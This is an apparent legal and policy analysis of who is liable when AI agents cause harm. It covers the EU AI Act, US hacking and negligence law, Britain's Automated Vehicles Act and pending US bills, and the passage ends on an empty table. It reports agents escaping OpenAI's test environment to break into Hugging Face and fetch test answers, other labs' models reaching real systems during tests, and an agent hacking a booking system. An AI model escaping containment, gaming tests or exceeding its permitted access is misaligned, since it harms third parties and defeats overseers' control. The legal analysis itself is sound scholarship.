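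The rules on oversight depend most explicitly on a human in control. The seller must design the system so that people can understand its abilities, notice anomalies, override it and stop it "in a safe state". But stopping an agent that has already sent two hundred rejections doesn't restore a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the employer isn't clearly obliged to carry out the oversight measures the seller designed. Reed and colleagues read the employer's duties as more demanding. On their reading, the employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people, and suspend the system when it has reason to think there may be a risk. The duty to suspend is useful against unforeseen hazards because it depends on what the employer notices rather than on what anyone predicted.

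Nannini and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This is a problem only for those who want to sell such agents. Applied strictly, the requirements will keep them out of hiring and other sensitive decisions from December 2027. The greater danger is that authorities will accept paperwork in place of compliance. Nannini and colleagues want sellers to start by listing everything the agent does to the outside world, every system it connects to and everyone it affects. Nobody could complete such a list for an agent that is free to find new suppliers, so a seller who took the task seriously would have to restrict the agent first.

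### Rules for the underlying models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models suit unforeseen hazards better. Developers of the most advanced models must look for and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks that come from a model's capabilities. A voluntary code of practice sets out how. Developers who follow it must always examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They must also search for others, using open-ended tests in which the model has tools and works as an agent. They add a safety margin for what they may have missed, and hold back a model if the risk is unacceptable.

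The European Commission defends the Act on similar grounds. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* maintains that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", and notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help bring it under the stricter rules. It also describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. The definitions do seem wide enough. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents fall under the Act, but object that its rules fit agents badly.

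Anthropic's experiment with an AI shopkeeper illustrates the limits of testing before release. In the first trial, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at *The Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the researchers couldn't have anticipated the tricks customers would play on it. They think the code works well against a single harmful request but much less well against an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy.

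An ordinary accident may be too small for the AI Act's rules on models and fall outside its list of high-risk uses. The peanuts in the sunflower seeds are not a systemic risk, and they don't involve a listed use such as hiring or policing. Food law still applies to the bakery, and product liability may apply to the seller. The AI Act would ensure that the packer's sales staff knew they were writing to an AI, but it would do little to prevent the accident.

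### Who checks

Companies mostly check their own systems. The Act requires no official approval before a system goes on sale, and only some systems need an outside assessment. Sellers decide which risk class their systems belong to, and in a study of 106 uses of AI, experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40%. The study dates from 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the final text, so the figure may be lower now. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but most of the people who write them come from industry, and the planned standard on accuracy won't specify how accurate a system has to be. The code of practice likewise leaves developers to choose "appropriate" measures. Gardhouse and colleagues counted 24 developers that had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta.

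Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for testing and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The postponement of the high-risk rules doesn't affect these powers, but an exemption for research may. Lawyers have argued about that exemption since AI agents broke into other companies' systems in July.

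The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that its AI Office supervises the models and any systems that their developers sell directly. National authorities supervise most other systems. If the bakery had bought its agent from the model's developer, the AI Office would be in charge. Because a separate software company sold it, a national authority and the AI Office might each see only half of the problem. The Act largely does not cover makers of the tools that agents use, such as a supplier's ordering software. Companies must report serious incidents only when they can establish a causal link to the AI, which is difficult when several systems contributed.

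The AI Office is also small. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Low pay makes hiring harder. Gardhouse and colleagues put senior technical salaries at the office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. The office can hire outside testers, and has invited bids for work on the safety of agents, but its own staff still need enough expertise to decide what to request and whether to trust the results.

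### Risk and uncertainty

More staff wouldn't solve the problem if the missing knowledge doesn't exist. Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where people know the possible outcomes and roughly how likely they are, from uncertainty, where they don't. A bakery oven catching fire is a risk. An unforeseen hazard is an extreme case of uncertainty, since nobody has even identified it as a possible outcome.

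*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this distinction to generative AI. Risk management developed for software that engineers could specify precisely. Generative models adapt and vary without limit, and people use them within poorly understood human systems. Howell concludes that regulation based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She would write rules for particular uses instead of AI in general, focus on remedying harm when it occurs, and rely on insurance to handle the uncertainty.

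The AI Act's lists partly support Howell's argument. Reed and colleagues complain that AI-generated deepfakes didn't fit neatly into the high-risk categories, and the ban on systems that make intimate images without consent came into force only this month, long after such images had become common. But without predicting the specific harm, a regulator can still require a spending cap, a list of approved suppliers or a duty to suspend an agent that behaves oddly. Howell's argument is therefore much weaker against rules that limit what an agent can do than against rules that try to list the harms.

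Her alternative also faces the problem Kovac starts from, since remedying harm afterwards requires someone who can pay. Insurance may not solve this, because an insurer would know no more than the regulator about what the bakery's agent might do next. The insurer could cap its payments, but the customer with the peanut allergy might then bear the rest of the loss.

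## The July 2026 intrusions by AI agents under existing law

The bakery accidents are invented, but in July 2026 AI agents did harm a company that had no part in running them, though nobody had told them to attack it. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the intruders were agents built on two of its models, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

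OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, in an isolated environment and with some of their usual safeguards switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI believes that the agents left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a few accounts on other services.

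By early August, Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Meta made a similar disclosure in the weeks after OpenAI's. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's models had also escaped from testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

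### Whether anyone had foreseen it

OpenAI called the intrusion "unprecedented", and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the company says it did not foresee its agents acting this way. But a company that isolates its test environment has at least considered that something might escape from it. The European Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted in Fortune (2026), includes "loss of control" and "cyber offense". Experts told Soares that policymakers had long identified the risks that the incident illustrated.

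OpenAI also had more specific warnings. Around the end of May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since conceded that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended.

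The July intrusions resemble the fire in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, where the kind of harm was foreseeable even though the exact accident was not. They were therefore not strictly a hazard nobody foresaw, which makes them an imperfect test of Kovac's argument. The law might be able to deal with them and still fail when a harm is of an entirely unknown kind. But if a victim can't get compensation even for these intrusions, a lack of foresight is unlikely to be the main reason.

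### Computer crime without a human intruder

Stan (2026) argues in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face. It is less clear when the intruder is an agent, because laws against hacking generally depend on what a person knew or intended. The main American federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, the intruder must know that the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors can't charge an agent, and nobody has suggested that the people running OpenAI's test wanted the agent to reach Hugging Face.

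The federal statute also lets some victims sue for their losses, but Congress excluded claims about the negligent design of software. A victim who could prove only that OpenAI had built or configured its agents carelessly would have to sue under another law.

The first lawsuit relies on California's hacking statute. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in a complaint dated 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone or something to access them. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant". OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

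To prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents, LASST cites AB 316, California's law against that defence. But LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and AB 316 doesn't obviously prevent OpenAI from replying that it didn't know what was happening.

LASST alleges that hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards and that OpenAI knew, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warnings in May and June support part of this. But knowing that agents sometimes get onto the internet is different from knowing that they are inside Hugging Face's servers, and the court may have to decide how specific the knowledge must be. It may also have to establish when OpenAI found out. According to HSF Kramer, OpenAI became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, whereas OpenAI said in July that its own security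 team had discovered the activity.

The California statute lets the owner or lessee of the computers or data sue if they suffered a loss. That describes Hugging Face much better than LASST, so the court may first have to decide whether LASST can sue at all. LASST mainly wants to prevent a repeat of the intrusions, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

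Hugging Face has worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and OpenAI has given it access to a programme for defenders against cyberattacks. Hugging Face may have good reasons to cooperate rather than sue. But if victims are often partners or customers of the few companies that build advanced models, those companies will face fewer claims than the harm they cause would justify, which would make them judgment-proof in Kovac's wider sense.

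### Negligence

A negligence claim wouldn't require Hugging Face to prove that OpenAI knew about the intrusion. Hugging Face would also avoid the bakery victims' problem of blame being divided among several companies, because OpenAI developed, deployed and used the agents itself. The only other company that might share the blame is the maker of any faulty software in the test environment.

Hugging Face would have to identify something a reasonable AI company would have done that OpenAI didn't. The obvious candidate is stopping the test after the alert on 27 June. Axios reports that on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents under test exploited a flaw in a machine that their test environment ran on, then gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. How much this later incident weakens OpenAI's defence depends on when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible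 for the earlier intrusion.

OpenAI could reply that it isolated the test and that there was no settled standard for running such tests. The law professor Ryan Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026)).

Hugging Face wouldn't need to explain what went on inside the models. Anat Lior, another law professor, compares the problem to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the car's data. The comparison isn't perfect, because nobody has written rules for testing a hacking agent that are as clear as the rule for red lights. But a court would probably learn more from OpenAI's records of the alert and the decision to continue than from the models' internal workings.

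Hugging Face may find it hardest to recover its financial losses, which probably consist mostly of staff time, investigators' fees and the cost of securing its systems again. Courts in many American states are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence when the two sides had no contract about the matter. An English court would have similar doubts, for the reasons that limited the factory's claim in *Spartan Steel*. Hugging Face could argue that the intruders damaged its property, but copying a private repository leaves the original intact. A claim that failed on this point would also fail against a careless human.

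### Strict liability for a dangerous activity

Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless if a court applied strict liability to OpenAI's test, as courts do to blasting with explosives. American courts generally apply this rule only to uncommon activities that carry a high risk of serious harm even when everyone is reasonably careful. Testing hacking agents with their safeguards off fits that description better than using a purchasing agent does, because only a few organisations do it and the danger comes from the ability they are trying to measure.

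Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. An article in Lawfare argues that AI may bring society benefits that developers can't charge for, such as fewer road accidents, so making developers liable too readily could discourage worthwhile work. That argument is stronger for AI in general than for this test. A court could impose strict liability on experiments with hacking agents without extending it to every chatbot.

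The warnings OpenAI missed would help Hugging Face prove negligence but hurt its case for strict liability. If stopping the test in June would have prevented the intrusion, reasonable care was enough to avoid the harm, and the activity looks less like blasting. Courts also usually apply strict liability to physical harm, and the intrusion injured nobody.

English law can hold people liable when something dangerous escapes from their land, a rule that dates from an 1868 case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. Judges have since limited the rule to exceptional uses of land and to damage to neighbouring land, so it is of little use to a website owner harmed by an agent that escaped from a test environment.

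### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce American consumer-protection law whether or not Hugging Face wants to sue. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

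The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without proving intent. To prove deception, it would have to find a statement likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. An intrusion alone is not such a statement, so the FTC would need to compare what the companies promised with what they did. A company that advertised secure testing while ignoring its own alerts might be vulnerable.

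Unfairness fits less well. The FTC would have to prove that a practice was likely to cause consumers substantial harm, that they could not reasonably avoid it, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. The agency has used this power against companies with poor data security, but those companies had usually exposed their own customers' information. Here the immediate victim was another business. The FTC could point to Hugging Face's users, but it would need evidence that the intrusion had harmed them or was likely to. Even if it succeeded, it normally can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind and can only obtain an order about future conduct.

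State attorneys general can use their states' consumer-protection, privacy and computer-crime laws. More than a dozen have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the intrusion, and Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

The European Commission also doesn't need a victim or a promise to act under the AI Act, but it would have to show that a developer had failed in its duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. In October its AI Office formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered weren't sufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In its first round of requests, the Commission asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break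 out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had only asked for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Its power to fine developers began on 2 August, after the July intrusions, although the duties themselves had already applied for a year. The companies could argue that the Commission may fine them only for failures that continued into August, and no court has ruled on that question either.

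Their main defence would be an exemption for research. The Act does not apply to the research, testing and development of AI that a company hasn't yet put on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in the real world. MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

The companies have a good argument that the intrusion wasn't real-world testing under the Act, which defines such testing as a company gathering data about a system outside the laboratory. OpenAI wasn't trying to do that. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

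The exemption's purpose supports the other side. Lawmakers can safely leave laboratory work unregulated when it affects nobody outside the laboratory, but that reason for the exemption no longer applies once an agent is downloading another company's code. The Commission says that developers of advanced models must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. That duty may not settle the matter, though, because someone still has to establish that the Act covers the model.

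The Commission could more easily act against OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol. As the trade association DIGITAL SME emphasises, Sol had been released and was available in Europe, so OpenAI already had duties under the Act to secure it and report serious incidents. However, OpenAI's technical report attributes the intrusion mainly to the research prototype. The Commission would therefore need to connect OpenAI's failures to Sol, for example by arguing that the same weak controls applied to Sol and the prototype.

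It could also argue that the prototype comes under the Act. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways of reading the Act to include internal use, along with the objections to them. The Act's preamble offers some support, because it exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to build its next product may not meet those conditions. The argument would be weaker for a prototype that was only being tested.

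Experts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. Arnold and Llerena treat reporting as voluntary. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider this incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. They note that OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it. The Commission evidently thinks at least some escapes from testing must be reported, since it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about the RubyGems incident in May.

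Another case exposed a gap in the reporting deadlines. OpenAI reported to the EU that its agents had taken over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The code of practice gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody had shown measurable harm to the wiki, so neither deadline clearly applied. The reporting rules are vaguest about odd behaviour that has not yet done damage, which is when regulators most need to hear about it.

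The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, makes a similar distinction for testing. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Here too, it is unclear whether an event that starts in a test and spreads beyond it would have to be reported.

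### Disagreement about the gap

In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published by the legal website Just Security on 2 December, Rossini (2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) also considers existing rules inadequate, but he sees liability as a promising way to control agents and proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

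Ryan Clarkson thinks that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can handle much of the problem, though he has an interest in saying so because his law firm has brought several cases against AI companies. The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to conflicts over who pays. A white paper from Stanford's CodeX centre argues only that an agent's autonomy shouldn't by itself free everyone from responsibility. Four lawyers at the firm Jones Walker consider this a cleaner way to frame lawsuits (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*).

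The Stanford paper and the critics could both be right. Hugging Face can identify the company responsible, and OpenAI would struggle to shift the blame to its software. But a claim may fail because the hacking statutes require knowledge or because the law limits compensation for financial loss. The knowledge requirement is a bigger problem with agents than with people, because an agent can carry out an elaborate intrusion without anyone at the company knowing. The limits on compensation are an old feature of the law that legislators could change without mentioning AI.

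Cases with several companies will be harder. Srinivasan (2026) thinks courts need rules beyond AB 316 for harm that agents from different developers cause together. Without records of each handover between agents, a victim may not be able to find out whose agent did what.

Even a single agent can create legal problems when its developer and user are different people. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. The user had asked only for a place, and the developer may never have heard of the booking system. Suing would cost the person who lost the place far more than the class is worth.

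## Whether the user, the maker or the agent itself should answer

The law could assign liability for the lost place in the fitness class to the man who wanted it, the company that trained his agent, or perhaps the agent itself. Economists choose between them by asking which of them would act differently if made to pay. The man could have told his agent to check with him before it changed anything. The company could have trained the agent to leave other people's bookings alone. The agent can't pay unless the law first lets it own property.

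### The user as employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally pays for harm that its employees do at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Employees often can't afford the damages, while the employer decides whom to hire, how to supervise them and how much work to give them.

Kovac applies the economics of this rule to AI. If the principal can observe or control how careful the agent is, liability gives her a reason to insist on the right amount of care. If she can't, she can at least decide how much to use the agent. Kovac holds that the rule fails for a truly autonomous agent.

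Making users liable can still reduce the harm done by the agents now on sale. The baker can't tell whether her purchasing agent accounts for the risk of chlorine gas, and docking its pay would achieve nothing, but she can limit where it shops and give it less work. Suppose each unsupervised order saves her $4 of work and causes strangers $5 of harm on average. She will let the agent place every order if she never pays for the harm, but will go back to ordering by hand if she pays for all of it. She doesn't need to know how the harm comes about to make that choice, but she does need a rough estimate of its average size, which is hard to get for a new model.

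Treating the user as the agent's employer also raises a technical problem. An employer usually answers for a wrong that the employee committed, and software can't commit a legal wrong because it isn't a legal person. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by making users directly liable for their agents, as many American states do with dog owners.

Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have built a classification scheme on this comparison. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains that they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. New York City's business chatbot, which told shopkeepers that they could serve cheese a rat had nibbled, is a Pomeranian because it is low risk and has a clear owner who has to put things right. An AI that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull,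 which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. Open-source models that thousands of people have copied and altered are foxes. A dangerous system that nobody controls or answers for is a wolf, an animal that medieval England exterminated.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face, which Farrar presents as one version of the wolf scenario, looks more like a pit bull that got over the fence, because the agents had a known operator, OpenAI. Owner liability fails only when the owner has disappeared or never existed, for example if an agent pays for its own servers and copies itself.

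Under old English law, a dog's owner was liable for a bite only if he knew that the dog was vicious, so in practice many owners were not liable for the first bite. The drawback of a similar rule for agents is that it would excuse the user the first time each new hazard appeared.

### The maker as the cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner would put the main liability on the manufacturer. The passenger in a self-driving car decides little more than where it goes. The company that designed the car controls how it drives, and can also learn from accidents across the whole fleet and update every car. Wagner concludes that the manufacturer is the "cheapest cost avoider", the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's term for whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost.

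Suppose a developer could spend $1 per user to stop its model from substituting dangerous chemicals, which would prevent $10 of expected harm. To achieve the same, the baker would have to spend $40 of her time checking orders. If the developer is liable, it spends the $1. If the baker is liable, she accepts the risk because checking would cost her more than the expected harm. It wouldn't matter whom the law made liable if she could tell which agent was safer, because she could pay $1 extra for it, but she usually can't tell.

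Wagner's argument suits a car better than a purchasing agent, because the manufacturer builds a car for one task and can forbid the owner to change its software. With the bakery's agent, the cheapest precaution might be for the developer to improve the model's judgement, for the seller to block hazardous products, or for the baker to check her shelf.

For a hazard nobody has identified, no one can say in advance whose precaution would be cheapest. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a more useful test in 1972, which places liability on the party best able to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them and to act on the comparison. That is usually the developer or the seller, because they see failures across many customers, while each customer sees only her own. Under strict liability, the company must decide how much to search for hazards, and it pays if it searched too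 little.

### Whether strict liability would deter innovation

The usual objection is that developers would withdraw useful products. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found good evidence of such an effect in medical implants. Vitek, a small American company, made jaw implants containing a DuPont polymer. The implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. DuPont eventually won, but the litigation was expensive, and suppliers stopped selling polymers to implant makers. Galasso and Luo found a large fall in new implant patents and no significant fall in new polymer patents.

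A model developer is in a similar position to DuPont. It sells a general ingredient to many small companies, most of which bring it little revenue and some of which could cause very expensive harm. If it had to pay for every accident, it might stop supplying the company that sells purchasing agents. Some of these withdrawals would be welcome, because a product shouldn't be on the market if its revenue can't cover the harm it does. But withdrawal is a loss when the product benefits people who don't pay for it, or when courts award damages greater than the harm.

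One way to reduce the risk is to apply strict liability only to the worst cases. In July the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill for American states. It would treat developing the most advanced AI models as an ultra-hazardous activity, but only when a model causes catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect. Start-ups, deployers and users would not be liable under the bill.

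This protects small companies, but the rule would apply where the threat of damages deters developers least, because catastrophes are the harms most likely to cost more than a developer owns. The bill would also not help the tenant above the bakery, who would have to rely on negligence or ordinary product liability.

### Making both of them pay

Kovac would combine the two rules, making the principal vicariously liable and the developer strictly liable. If only the developer pays, the baker has no reason to restrict her agent, and if only the baker pays, the developer has little reason to improve the model.

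But how the baker and the developer divide liability affects how careful she is. Suppose a list of approved suppliers would cost her $5 a week in lost savings and prevent $8 a week of expected harm. If she pays for all the harm, she adopts the list. If she and the developer split every loss equally, the list saves her only $4, so she doesn't adopt it. It would be better for the developer to pay for accidents unless the baker was careless, in which case she pays. She then adopts the list to avoid an $8 liability, and the developer bears the remaining risk. But a court then has to decide what counts as due care with a new kind of agent.

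Under a second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), developers, distributors and deployers could instead be jointly and severally liable. A victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and they would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. If the seller of the bakery's agent had gone bankrupt, the developer would have to cover the seller's share. The bill would also void any contract between businesses that shifts a frontier developer's liability to someone else. Without this clause, a developer could use its bargaining power to make every small reseller promise to reimburse it.

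Kovac also wants to extend liability from whoever caused the harm to the company behind them. Akey and Appel's study of polluting subsidiaries supports this for parent companies, but how much further the principle should reach is less clear. A parent company can tell its subsidiary what to do, whereas a developer may license its model to thousands of resellers it has never met. Making the developer liable for all of them would encourage it to vet them or, as the polymer suppliers did, to drop the small ones.

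Kovac also adds criminal liability, since prison can deter somebody who has no money to lose. Serious crimes usually require intent, knowledge or recklessness, and nobody can intend a hazard they haven't thought of. Criminal law can still punish conduct that is dangerous whatever happens next, such as switching off an agent's logs or lying to a regulator about test results. But the threat of prison may also discourage engineers from writing down warnings, since they could be jailed for ignoring them.

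### How Britain moved responsibility out of the driver's seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the most developed attempt to move responsibility from the user to the maker. Before a car may drive itself, a company must take responsibility for it as the "authorised self-driving entity". This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. The company must show that it is of good repute and in good financial standing, so a company with no money can't take on the role.

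The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, prosecutors can't charge that person with careless driving or speeding. The user-in-charge must still insure the car, keep it roadworthy and take over when the car gives proper warning. If a car is meant to travel with nobody able to take over, a licensed operator takes on most of these duties, so each duty falls on someone who can carry it out.

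The company's criminal liability is narrower than some summaries of the Act suggest. If a car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right, or withdraw its authorisation. The company and a responsible manager commit a crime if they give false safety information or withhold what they should have disclosed, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Making it an offence to withhold information deals fairly well with the engineer who would rather not write things down.

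Under an earlier statute, from 2018, the car's insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to find out whether a sensor, a line of code or a missed update caused the crash.

The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no serious accident has tested it. It would also be hard to copy for general agents. Parliament could define when control passes from driver to car, because a car either is or isn't driving itself. The baker gave her agent a goal, a budget and a list of passwords on different days, and she could interrupt it whenever she liked, so there was no single moment when control passed to it.

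### The proposals in Congress

American officials agree more on holding AI developers liable than on passing a law to do it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Bessent and David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, want to rely on existing liability law, Eastland reports. President Trump has added that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. Existing law doesn't ensure that creators are liable. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

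On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to Targeted News Service. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The supplier whose yeast spoiled would therefore no longer have to name a precaution that the developer had missed. The supplier would presumably still have to prove that the agent caused its loss, and how much it could recover would depend on whether the final text covered lost business as well as spoiled goods.

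US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking, and a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

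The developer's test would close the gap that the July intrusions exposed. Nobody would have to prove that OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, or that anyone had foreseen a particular attack. OpenAI knew that the agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it, so the argument would be about the safeguards. But the Australian in the fitness case would probably escape liability as an operator, since he asked only for a place in a class.

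Accounts of the bill differ on how much a prosecutor would have to prove. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that it would make companies liable for "reckless design" and users liable for reckless deployment. Proving recklessness normally requires showing that a company consciously ignored a serious risk, which is harder than showing that it should have known better. The difference matters because Murphy has said executives could face prison. Reports from the same week also disagree on whether the bill had been introduced. Roll Call's article and LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* report that the senators planned to introduce it, while Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that they already had.

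The idea has support in both parties, but Republican support is limited. At a hearing that Hawley chaired on 30 September, several senators called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Roll Call reports that most of the other Republicans on the panel were closer to Trump's position and stressed competition with China.

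Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested two changes at the hearing, LaCasse reports. Congress could let consumers sue developers and deployers for losses when an agent carries out a cyberattack, and it could impose strict liability when an AI-related attack causes death or serious physical injury. The second change would not have helped Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, but it would apply if an agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died or were seriously injured as a result.

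Two older proposals follow product liability more closely. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask the court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent, as the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains. This rule is a good answer to the problem of firms that can't pay, because it releases the deployer only when a solvent developer can still be sued.

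Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft helps less than any other federal proposal with hazards nobody foresaw, because a defendant could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

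| Proposal | Who would pay | What a victim or prosecutor would have to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
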